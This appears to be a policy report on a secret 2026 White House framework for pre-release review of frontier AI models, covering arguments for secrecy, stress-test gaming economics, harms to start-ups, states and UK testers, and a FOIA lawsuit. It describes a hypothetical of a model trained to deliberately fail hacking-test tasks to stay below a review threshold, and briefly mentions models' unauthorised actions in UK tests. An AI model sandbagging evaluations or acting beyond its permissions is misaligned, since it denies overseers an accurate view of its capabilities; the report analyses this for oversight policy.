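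Trump held a public event with AI companies on 29 September, but it concerned a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. The one-page document calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to follow up on problems, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The accord does not explain how the government reviews the companies' models.

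Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and the White House then published some of the accord's deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's report mentions no plan to release the August framework, and no leaked copy appears to have become public by then.

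## The reasons for secrecy and how well they hold

The White House has said very little about why it keeps the framework private, and it gave Semafor no answer in August. The anonymous official's remark that unclassified documents need not be broadcast describes what officials may do, not why they chose to do it. The exemptions that government lawyers later claimed in court do not explain the choice either, because FOIA generally permits an agency to withhold an exempt record without requiring it to.

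Others have offered better reasons, including the Semafor columnist Reed Albergotti, who partly defended the decision. More reasons can be inferred from the order or borrowed from other kinds of regulation.

| Reason for secrecy | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Adversaries would learn what the government can detect | Implied by the order, which makes the benchmark classified; Albergotti makes a similar point |
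| Developers would tune their models to the test | An old argument in bank regulation; no official is known to have used it for the framework |
| Companies share more when their secrets are safe | Implied by the order's confidentiality terms |
| The science is too young for fixed public rules | Albergotti |
| Publication would make a voluntary scheme look like regulation | An inference from the White House's denial that it was conducting oversight |

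A good reason for secrecy may still not justify what the White House did. It might justify hiding the test but not the rule, or the company's results but not the list of participants. It also has to explain why developers could read the framework when the public could not.

### What adversaries could learn

If a hacking benchmark covered twelve ways of breaking into a power company, a foreign intelligence service that saw it could guess which methods American officials understand and look for others. Some tasks may also expose flaws that nobody has repaired. Albergotti argued in Semafor that the review could give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

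This is a strong reason to keep the test secret. It also applies to some results, because if a report showed that a named model can break into a particular product, criminals would know which tool to use. It is a weaker reason to keep participants' names secret. Intruders might use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for a powerful model, but Anthropic published the names of several Mythos partners in April and evidently thought the risk acceptable.

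The need to hide what American testers can detect is a weak reason to keep the rule itself secret. A spy would learn nothing more about those abilities from knowing which office a developer should contact and how many days ahead. Officials can black out any paragraph that describes how the government guards its copies of models.

Fear of adversaries can justify telling some developers and not the public. A company needs to know what testers found in its own model, and its staff can get security clearances. But this reasoning supports classified briefings to particular people about particular models. The official said the framework was unclassified, and officials showed it to staff from several competing companies, which would have been careless if it had contained detection secrets.

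### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the enemy doesn't have the key. Many soldiers have to know how a cipher machine works, and an army can't easily replace it, whereas a key is short and the few people who need it can change it in minutes. So it makes sense to design a cipher whose security depends only on keeping the key secret.

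Openness also lets outsiders look for mistakes. NIST chose the encryption standard AES through a public competition in which anyone could try to break the entries, and the US government later approved AES for protecting classified information.

In a model review, the procedure resembles the cipher machine and the test questions resemble the key. Officials can write new questions if the old ones leak, but they can't easily replace a procedure that several agencies and companies already use. If they had followed Kerckhoffs's advice, they would have drafted the framework so that publishing it did no harm.

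The comparison between ciphers and AI tests has limits. A cipher's designers can limit the secret to a short string of digits, whereas a new set of hacking tasks may take experts months to write. A developer that knows the general type of task can also train for it without seeing the questions. Banks don't publish the exact rules they use to flag suspicious payments, because thieves would keep their transfers just under the limit. Secrecy of this kind rarely lasts, but even a temporary delay can be useful. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, officials who want to hide a procedure must therefore justify doing so, but the principle gives much less guidance on how they should handle the details of a test.

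### Why gaming counts against telling developers

Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks, and a model that solves 120 or more falls under the review. A developer that knew this could train its model to fail 90 of the tasks while leaving it able to do similar tasks outside the test. The model would solve at most 110 and avoid the review. A developer that wanted to advertise its model's defensive skills could instead train it to solve more of the test's tasks.

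Only a developer can game the test. A professor or journalist who reads it can't change how OpenAI's next model performs. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to keep the test from developers, and it justifies keeping the test from the public only because developers can read anything made public.

According to The Next Web, officials treat the threshold as classified but share it with developers "as appropriate". Preventing gaming can't be the reason for telling only developers, because they are the ones who could game the threshold. There may be a good reason to tell them, since a developer has to know whether its model is covered.

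In August, the invited companies may have learned nothing that would help them game the benchmark, because the framework reportedly left its key terms undefined and the benchmark seems to have been a separate document. If so, publishing the framework would have been as safe as showing it to the companies.

### The economics of a secret test

Bank regulators have argued about gaming for years. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has run stress tests that estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that banks with full knowledge of the Fed's models would take risks that the models missed. Banks complained that without that knowledge they could prepare carefully and still fail the tests unexpectedly. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses this trade-off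 mathematically, and the *Journal of Finance* published a later version in 2023.

In their account, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. The bank always wants the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset would hold up reasonably well. The bank can keep the risky asset if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. Otherwise, it must swap the asset for the safe one and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

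The bank gains *u* if it passes and loses *c* if it fails, and its chance of passing is *p*. It will take the risky asset if *p* × *u* is at least (1 − *p*) × *c*. This requires at least a 50% chance of passing if *c* equals *u*, and at least 95% if *c* is 19 times *u*.

When the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank games the test by buying whatever passes, including assets it knows are worse than the regulator thinks. When the estimate is secret, the bank has to rely on its own knowledge, and an asset it knows to be bad will probably fail. Secrecy therefore discourages the bank from buying bad assets, but a nervous bank may avoid good ones too.

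In an invented example, a bold bank will buy a package of loans if it has at least a 50% chance of passing the test, while a cautious bank needs at least a 95% chance. Each can buy one good package, worth $100 million to society, and one bad package that would cost society $100 million. Good packages pass a hard test 90% of the time and bad ones 30%. For an easy test, the figures are 97% and 80%. A package that fails has no effect on society.

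| Policy | Bold bank | Cautious bank | Combined benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, hard test | Buys good loans only: $90m | Buys nothing: $0 | $90m |
| Secret, easy test | Buys both: $17m | Buys good loans only: $97m | $114m |
| Revealed, hard test | Buys whatever passes: $60m | Buys whatever passes: $60m | $120m |
| Revealed, easy test | Buys whatever passes: $17m | Buys whatever passes: $17m | $34m |

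The main result in Leitner and Williams is that a regulator that can freely adjust the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. The best test would be secret and hard if the regulator faced only the bold bank, and secret and easy if it faced only the cautious one.

Secrecy can do worse than disclosure when the regulator can't adjust the mark. If the law fixed a hard test, the cautious bank would buy nothing under secrecy but would bring society $60 million under disclosure. Secrecy can also do worse when very different banks must meet the same mark, which is why disclosing a hard test gives the best result for the two banks together. Leitner and Williams proved this for an extreme case in which half the banks lose nothing by failing and the other half won't accept any risk of failing. Secrecy has no effect on the first group and stops the second from making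 any risky investment, however useful.

The regulator can also reveal a little, for example by telling a bank only whether its estimate for an asset is above some level. Leitner and Williams found that this can work better than complete secrecy, particularly when a bank has a strong appetite for risk or little to lose by failing. The order similarly lets a developer ask whether its model is covered without learning how officials reached the answer.

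### How far a model review resembles a bank test

A developer, like a bank, knows its product better than the government does and may want to take more risk than the public would like. Over-caution is a danger in AI too. After the June shutdown, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a classifier that blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Developers also differ greatly. A large company can survive a month's delay that might ruin a start-up, yet the order provides for a single threshold. By Leitner and Williams's reasoning, such differences favour disclosure.

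However, a bank knows what happens if it fails, whereas outsiders don't know what failure means under the framework, or whether a developer can fail at all. If a bad result has no consequences, *c* is zero and a secret test deters nobody. If it could lead to another export ban, *c* is very large and developers may hold back useful models. Officials who want secrecy to produce sensible caution should therefore publish the consequences of failing.

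The theory also leaves out adversaries. The tasks in a cyber test might help a hacker a lot, while the Fed's equations wouldn't help anyone rob a bank, so the case for hiding an AI test is stronger than the case for hiding a bank test.

Neither point supports keeping the rule secret. In the main version of the theory, the regulator publicly commits to a pass mark and a disclosure policy, and hides only its estimate. The main result still holds if the regulator can't commit in advance, but even then the bank understands how the regulator will decide. Leitner and Williams studied what regulators should tell banks, and referred readers to an informal discussion by Goldstein and Leitner on the separate question of what to tell the public.

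### The Federal Reserve opens its models

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed giving up most of the secrecy around its stress tests. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) would have the Fed publish full documentation for its 21 models every year, including the equations, coefficients and known limitations. The Fed would also invite comments on each year's hypothetical recession, and would answer comments on any important change to the models before using it.

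Fed staff made the case for publishing in a memo to the board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). They expected banks to plan better if they knew how the Fed would judge them, academics and financial analysts to suggest improvements, and investors to get a clearer view of each bank's risks. The Fed could have helped banks plan by briefing them privately, but the other benefits depend on people outside the banks, so it could get them only by publishing.

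Stephen Miran, a Fed governor who supported the plan, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the stress test had never "faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide". Kupiec had complained in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders couldn't check how accurate regulators were because the models were confidential. A secret hacking benchmark has the same problem. If it misses an important kind of attack, the security researchers most likely to notice can't see the benchmark.

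Another governor, Michael Barr, refused to support the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and would make their balance sheets look better before the test. He complained that the Fed admitted in the proposal that gaming would increase but made no attempt to measure the effect. He pointed out that the Fed could not make the models secret again if publication turned out to be a mistake.

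Barr also feared that the test would get easier every year, because banks would object to the parts of a model that raised their costs and keep quiet about the parts that were too lenient. This worry applies more strongly to the AI framework. Anyone can answer a bank's comments on a public proposal, but officials reportedly took edits from three AI companies in private, and nobody outside government had a chance to argue for stricter terms.

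The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely matched the proposal, and Barr cast the only vote against them, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banking groups had sued the Fed for more openness in December 2024, so the decision doesn't prove that regulators had stopped worrying about gaming. The Fed has not yet run an annual test under the final rules, and Barr may turn out to be right.

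Still, the Fed was fairly open even when it kept its models secret. It published each year's scenarios in advance, its policy for designing them, and every tested bank's projected losses. Zhao (2023) notes that regulators in Europe commonly publish their methods in full, but warns that disclosure helps banks manipulate what they report. Bank regulators disagree about how much of the test to reveal, but hardly any of them propose hiding the rule.

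### Protecting companies' secrets

A developer that gives the government access to an unreleased model risks a leak to rivals or thieves. The review is formally voluntary, so a worried developer can decline it, whereas large banks must take part in the Fed's reviews. The order's drafters therefore had good reason to promise confidentiality.

This reason applies to the company's data and many of the results. It may also apply to a participant's name before a launch, since news that a developer has submitted a model could reveal the launch date, but it mostly stops applying to the name after the launch. Google and OpenAI both volunteered that officials had seen their models.

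Companies' need for confidentiality doesn't justify hiding the framework, because the framework belongs to the government. Publishing it might even encourage companies to share more. A start-up's lawyer would want to know who can copy the model, how long the government may keep it and what happens after a leak. She is more likely to recommend taking part if she can read the answers.

The reason also doesn't support telling developers as a group. Each company's secrets need protection from its competitors at least as much as from the public. OpenAI, for example, would presumably object if officials showed its results to Google. Yet competitors were shown the same document at the August briefing.

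### A young science

Albergotti mainly argued that people should not fear officials were hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to become safe. Researchers still don't know exactly how large language models work, and he saw little expectation that anyone could certify one as safe. But he conceded that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence.

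He has a point about fixed rules. A threshold that looks demanding now may be out of date within a few months, and officials may not want to defend it in public every time they change it. Barr similarly argued that yearly public comment would stop Fed staff from adjusting the models quickly. But officials can publish a rule, mark it as provisional, and replace it when they learn more, without inviting comments on every revision.

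The history of flying also suggests a reason for openness. In 1926, when aviation was young and dangerous, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which led to public rules for pilots and aircraft. The act also required the Commerce Department to make public the causes of accidents. Albergotti himself wrote that safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes, and engineers who aren't at the briefings can't learn from mistakes they never hear about.

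At most, the immaturity of the science justifies delay in settling the test and the threshold. It is a good reason to consult developers, who have much of the expertise, but a poor reason to exclude university researchers who could help advance the science. It is also hard to reconcile with the fear of adversaries, since a foreign spy would learn little from the framework if it contains little of substance.

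### Voluntary schemes and regulation

A published government text can take on force its drafters never intended. Insurers may ask whether a company follows it, and a judge may treat it as evidence of what a careful developer would do. The administration also had political reasons to worry about this. David Sacks had reportedly warned Trump in May that a voluntary review could become compulsory, and the White House later denied that it was conducting oversight.

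Of the five reasons, this one best fits what the White House did, because it applies directly to the rule and gives officials no reason to hide the rule from the companies. That fit does not prove it was the motive, and no official is known to have offered it as an explanation.

The wish to keep the scheme voluntary is also a poor justification for secrecy. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, the Biden administration published the companies' commitments that year, and both remained voluntary. People judge whether a scheme is voluntary by what happens to those who refuse, and a published text could have said that nothing would happen to them. Without one, a developer that wants to decline can't cite the sentence that says it may. Secrecy didn't spare the White House the accusation of compulsion either, since Adam Thierer was calling the arrangement licensing in all but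 name within days.

### Telling a few people first

The best argument for briefing some parties early comes from coordinated disclosure, in which security researchers tell a manufacturer about a software flaw before telling the public. The researcher sets a deadline, often 90 days, and then publishes the details so that users can check that they are safe and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the manufacturer has done nothing by the deadline, the researcher usually publishes anyway.

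The manufacturer hears of the flaw first, as in the firmware briefing of 2010, so that it can repair the flaw before criminals learn of it. The deadline for disclosure matters as much as the secrecy, because a manufacturer that could keep a flaw private indefinitely would have little reason to hurry.

Disclosing flaws privately can go wrong even with a deadline, because whoever chooses who hears first may leave out people who need to know. In 2017 researchers privately told the main chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected most of the world's computers. When the public found out in January 2018, smaller cloud companies that had not been told had to rush to protect their customers.

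Coordinated disclosure is a good model for the results of a review. If government testers find that a new model will help anyone break into a hospital's network, they should tell the developer at once and the public after the repair. NIST's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 went roughly this way. The White House took a similar approach to rules in 2017, when it published its charter for handling software flaws but kept many of the flaws secret.

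The framework is harder to fit into this pattern because it describes a procedure, which readers can't use to attack anyone. Officials could still have defended giving the companies a short head start, since they might have spotted unworkable terms before everyone else read them. But the companies had already had that opportunity in late July, when three companies sent back edits. A 90-day deadline from the 4 August briefing would have expired on 2 November, and the framework was still unpublished in December.

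## What exclusion does to smaller developers, researchers, states and allies

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally kept smaller and open-source AI companies out of their conversations about the framework. Researchers and state legislators could not read the text either, and nobody has reported that an allied government saw it. How much each group lost depends on what it would have done with the text.

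### The incumbent-advantage argument

A developer that has read the framework can plan a launch around the review, while a rival that hasn't must guess whether its model is covered and what the government will want. *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Chavez, 2026), a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework's text, argues that this favours established companies. Chavez, who co-founded the San Francisco start-up studio super{set}, wrote that early-stage companies have no government-relations departments or "seats at undisclosed tables", so investors become less willing to back challengers.

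Knowing whether a rule covers its model can be worth a lot to a developer. Suppose a company about to launch a model thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule covers it. Submitting the model for review would delay the launch by 30 days. If the company skips the review and the model is covered, officials will restrict it for 90 days. Each lost day costs the company $1 million.

If the company doesn't know the rule, it can submit the model as a precaution, which costs $30 million, or launch without submitting it. The expected cost of launching is 30% × $90 million, or $27 million, so the company launches. If it knew the rule, it would submit the model only if the model was covered, at an expected cost of 30% × $30 million, or $9 million. Knowing the rule is therefore worth $18 million to the company.

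The secrecy also hurts the government. In the example, the company would submit every covered model for review if it could read the rule. Because it can't, it launches without review, and there is a 30% chance that a covered model goes on sale before officials have tested it.

The value of the rule depends heavily on how unsure the developer is:

| Developer's estimate of the chance that its model is covered | Best expected cost without the rule | Expected cost with the rule | Value of the rule |
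|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.5m (launches) | $1.5m | $3m |
| 30% | $27m (launches) | $9m | $18m |
| 95% | $30m (submits) | $28.5m | $1.5m |

With Astra, OpenAI was roughly in the position described in the bottom row, since it could hardly have doubted that its most capable model would interest the government. Most start-ups are in the top row or don't train large models. It is too broad to say that secrecy hurts small developers in general, because the companies with the most to lose are challengers whose models are getting close to the frontier. Still, a $3 million loss could be serious for a start-up, while an $18 million loss would hardly affect Google.

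The example assumes that the text would settle whether a model is covered, but the real framework reportedly leaves "state of the art" and "national security risk" undefined. Suppose that reading a vague text has a 40% chance of raising the company's estimate to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. The company would submit the model in the first case and launch in the second, at an average cost of $17.4 million. The vague text would be worth $9.6 million, about half as much as a clear one. The undefined terms may also have limited the invited companies' head start.

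The expected length of the penalty also matters. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A developer that expected a ban of that length and cared only about lost days would skip a 30-day review even if it knew its model was covered, so the rule would be of no use to it. But Anthropic's ban had no end date when it began, and a start-up with a few months' cash could not safely assume that a second ban would be as short.

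The order lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but this doesn't fully replace access to the framework's text. Asking means revealing an unannounced product, and in September even companies that had seen the framework were unsure how to approach officials. A developer that already talks to the White House every week would find this much easier. Some of the incumbents' advantage therefore comes from their relationships with officials. Publishing the framework wouldn't remove that part of the advantage, but it would at least tell other developers which office to contact.

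### Open models outside the review

The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which spares their developers a month's delay and the risk of handing an unreleased model to the government. Nolan reported the view that this helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but also the worry that customers will turn to "government-approved" closed models instead.

Both effects are plausible, but neither prediction came with sales figures. A hospital that has to justify its choice of software to an insurer might well prefer a model that the government has reviewed, while a start-up looking for the cheapest model probably wouldn't care. Without an official list of reviewed models, though, the hospital has to rely on what developers choose to announce, which makes "government-approved" a weak selling point. Publishing a list would make it a stronger one, which could hurt open developers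 unless they could also volunteer for review.

The exemption would also be more useful to developers if they could read it. A company that plans to publish its model weights currently can't show an investor the sentence that exempts it.

Several of the most capable open models are Chinese, which complicates the argument about who benefits. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, concluded that the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies dominating closed AI than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, thought a voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

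Moonshot gets a boost if its American competitors wait a month for officials while it publishes when it likes, even though Hoefer is right that the White House could not expect a Chinese developer to volunteer. The advantage may not last, because the administration has other ways to act against Chinese models. Axios reported that officials had considered an advisory discouraging their use and trade restrictions that would block unlicensed American access to them.

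There is also a safety argument against the exemption. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is therefore arguably more useful for an open model than for a closed one. If officials have a good answer to this argument, it is not public.

### Businesses that build on frontier models

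Most companies that depend on frontier models do not make them. Arthur Rothrock, a practising lawyer, runs Legion LegalTech, which sells software for drafting court documents. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock, 2026), he described losing Fable 5 in June without notice. He had four large projects under way with the model, and two of his engineers were using it. Legion had not yet launched a product that relied on it. If it had, lawyers with court deadlines would have lost their drafting software.

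Rothrock has to decide how much to spend on protection against another shutdown. Legion tunes its software to how each model behaves, so changing models sets the work back by weeks. He could move some of his few engineers from product development to building backups that run on other companies' models or on Legion's own hardware. He wrote that this might be prudent or wasteful, depending on what makes officials intervene. He also doesn't know whether the framework limits access by nationality, as the June ban did, and all of Legion's other developers work in Canada.

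Rothrock offers the best evidence of actual harm because he describes what happened to his own company, but the framework did not cause that harm. Commerce used export-control powers, which the order did not change, to impose the ban seven weeks before officials finished the framework. He might not learn from the full framework whether Commerce could switch off his tools again.

He also complained of a "two-tier market". About 100 organisations reportedly got Mythos 5 back before everyone else, and he had no way to find out whether any of them competed with Legion. Publishing the rule might show him how a company gets onto such a list, but he would need the participants' names to know which competitors were on it.

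Chavez also wrote, more broadly, that investors can cope with demanding rules but "cannot function in markets with rules that are unknown". He has spent more than 25 years building data and AI companies, some of which exist because published regulations gave customers a problem to solve. For example, a start-up can sell software that helps businesses comply with a privacy law only if its engineers can read the law. But his claim is exaggerated by his own account, since super{set} was about to finance two young AI companies and form a third. The secrecy seems to have made his investments riskier without stopping them.

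The third business witness, Griff Bohm, is a partner at Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that measure and certify the safety of AI systems. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) quotes his argument that an investor can price a burdensome rule but not an "unknowable regulatory regime". A start-up that has to guess the specification for a testing tool may have to rebuild the tool when the real one appears. Unlike many critics of the framework, Bohm said he favoured a review like the one the administration had set up, so he is harder to dismiss as an opponent of regulation. But he has a commercial interest in publication, because a detailed public standard would bring customers to the companies his firm invests in.

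The witnesses are good sources on their own plans and problems, but much weaker evidence of how common those problems are. Protect Democracy chose them because they supported its case, and a founder who wasn't bothered by the secrecy would have had no reason to sign anything. Neither Chavez nor Rothrock gave a figure for his losses or named a company that investors had refused to fund because of the framework.

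In their declarations, Chavez and Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, summarised the government's actions in almost the same words, and both said they were relying on public reporting. These summaries probably came from a shared draft and should count as one account. The useful evidence in the declarations is what the witnesses experienced themselves.

### Industry influence and the coalition letter

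On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, led the effort. The other signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, to Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader.

In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages for confidentiality or national security. They also argued that members of Congress needed the full framework for the AI legislation they were trying to write.

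The signatories warned that sharing the text only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. The coalition was broad, so the demand for publication did not come from one political side. But its breadth is not evidence that capture took place, and the letter gives no example of a term the companies obtained.

The reported contents don't show how much influence the companies had either. Some terms, such as submitting a model only shortly before launch, would suit the three companies that edited the July draft, while others, such as high-security storage, look like burdens. A researcher would need the draft, the companies' edits and the final text to judge their influence.

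Earlier research gives some reason for concern. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

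Private comments on an unpublished draft give companies a good opportunity to set the agenda. But the experts' main fear differs from the argument that incumbents gain an advantage. A lenient voluntary review could suit OpenAI without hurting its smaller competitors, and any harm would fall on the public. The interviews record what informed people believed two years before the framework existed, and they do not measure how far companies changed any particular policy.

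### What researchers and journalists cannot check

Suppose a university team discovers that a model sold to the public can take over a hospital's computer network. The government might have missed the danger, or seen it and let the launch go ahead. It might have decided that the model wasn't covered, or the developer might never have submitted it. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and at present the team couldn't tell which was true.

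A published rule would show the team which models officials expected to receive, at what stage, and what they were supposed to do after finding a serious problem. A list of participants would show whether the developer had taken part. The team would still need at least a summary of the results to learn whether the government's test had missed the danger.

Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If he covered one company's model and exempted a rival's with the same abilities, researchers would not know about either decision.

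Reporters have a similar problem. Hendrix said Tech Policy Press had covered classified programmes before, but never an unclassified regulatory structure whose details only a few private parties had been allowed to see. His reporters cannot check officials' descriptions of the framework against its text. He wanted to investigate whether access had favoured government insiders or benefactors, but said he was not alleging that it had.

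He was less careful about who had read the framework. He wrote that the organisations on the private access list knew its contents, as did the participating companies. That list was the June annex for Mythos 5, which Commerce drew up five weeks before officials finished the framework. The organisations' permission to use the model doesn't show that they later saw the text.

Researchers can still learn a lot without the framework. They can test any model they can buy, and they can read developers' safety reports, which for Astra included work by outside testers. But they can usually run their own tests only after launch, when attackers have the model too, and only on the public version with its safeguards on.

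Jake Taylor, who helped establish CAISI, wanted the government to go beyond publishing the rule. In an article that Hendrix submitted with his declaration, Taylor called for public, standardised testing tools and argued that trusted, independent standards were worth the risk of revealing something to adversaries. He is right that outsiders could then find mistakes in the tests, but the government would probably still need some hidden tasks to check the scores, because public tests might be gamed.

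Outside criticism is most useful while officials are still deciding how the review should run. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published in Tech Policy Press the day after the briefing, De Mooy (2026) warned that a process built on White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing frontier AI. By the time a researcher gets the text through a lawsuit, companies and agencies may have spent a year organising their work around it.

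### State legislators

In late August California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 813, which would create a state commission on AI standards. The commission would designate independent organisations to assess the risks of AI systems. Like the federal review, certification would be voluntary for developers and would rely on technical tests.

Josh Becker, a state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had voted for the bill. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Becker, 2026), he explained that the state's standards could cover cyber-security, models that act on their own, and exfiltration, meaning the removal of a model or data from its owner's control. The federal framework might cover the same subjects, but legislators had to decide whether to copy it, add to it or depart from it without being able to read it.

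State legislators' ignorance of the federal rule could be expensive for developers. If federal testers wanted a model kept in a secure facility for the month before launch, and a California assessor wanted to examine it that same month, the company might have to prepare two separate secure systems or postpone the launch. Legislators who had read the framework could allow one arrangement to serve both the testers and the assessor.

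Becker also described how the state had handled its own bill, SB 813. The legislature published every version of the text and held open hearings. When consumer advocates objected to a provision on legal liability, legislators removed it in public and the advocates dropped their opposition. This example is good evidence that officials can write a voluntary AI scheme in the open, but weaker evidence about the federal review. SB 813 would set up an organisation to choose standards, while federal officials were also designing a classified test of hacking ability.

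He was also worried about preemption, or federal law overriding state law. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI rules in 2025, but federal officials reportedly still maintained that state AI laws might be preempted, and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against another state's AI law. An unpublished voluntary framework would be a weak legal basis for overriding a statute, so the threat to California probably comes from other federal laws and lawsuits, though a legislator can't rule out a conflict with the framework without reading it.

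The lawsuit came too late to help with the votes on SB 813. Protect Democracy filed it on 1 September, and California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in an even-numbered year. The suit asked for the records by the end of the month. Becker, who signed his declaration on 30 August, had partly allowed for this, writing that the state would still need the information when it put any new safety law into practice.

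### Britain's AI testers

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The evidence for this request is stronger than for most private instructions to developers because officials from both governments described it.

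A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the public learned of this policy from an anonymous official. The policy fits the order's timing, although the order doesn't say whether an allied government's testers count as trusted partners.

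The clearest effect so far is that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access. Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to reach more partners in the US and abroad. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the request, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has withheld anything because of it.

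The institute was involved earlier with Fable 5, helping to test its safeguards before the launch. If American officials now take their full 30 days and a developer launches the following day, British testers will have no time with the model before its public release. The developer could wait for them, but it would lose sales with each extra week, and the institute can't require it to wait because developers grant access voluntarily.

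The administration has a reasonable case for going first. A model that finds software flaws is safer to share once the owners of important networks have used it to fix their own flaws, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. Officials might also cite the models' unauthorised actions during UK AISI's July tests as a reason, though none is known to have done so.

These arguments support a short delay for particular models, and allies could plan for a delay if they knew how long it would last. In August, before the request became public, senators argued in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) that a "clear public framework" would reassure allies that America was still the safest and most reliable source of advanced AI. A British minister could read such a framework to find out whether UK AISI would get a model before its launch, and could ask for better terms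 if it would not.

The delay may also hurt Americans. Two teams are more likely than one to find a dangerous weakness before launch, and the British institute has far more money than CAISI. It also publishes findings on named models, whereas CAISI had stopped publishing its reports by August. If British testers get a model only after its launch, American hospitals and banks will lack one of the few independent accounts of what it can do when they decide whether to use it.

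## September to November 2026: the lawsuit for the framework's text

The groups left out of the August briefing had no right to attend it, but anyone can request federal records under FOIA. On 7 August, three days after the briefing, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had imposed the June export controls. The group asked for six kinds of record about the framework and GOLD EAGLE, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It later told the court that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

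Mitchell reported that Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had already filed his own request by 5 August.

### Twelve weeks from request to refusal

An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request. A requester can ask for faster processing if its main work is informing the public and the matter is urgent, and the agency must decide whether to grant this within ten days. On the tenth day, ONCD replied that it would answer "in more than 20 days due to limited resources". ONCD may well have been short of staff, since its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions a single full-time contract lawyer who specialises in FOIA. Protect Democracy treated the reply as a refusal to speed up the request and appealed the next day. BIS and the Treasury did not reply in time, and OSTP said the request had to be submitted another way.

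Federal agencies are often slow to answer Freedom of Information Act requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order a judge can make before deciding the case. The order would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September, and to release every non-exempt record by 30 September along with a Vaughn index of the records they withheld. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that a later victory would come too late, because Congress, state legislators and investors were about to make decisions that depended on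 the records. New models were also going through the review.

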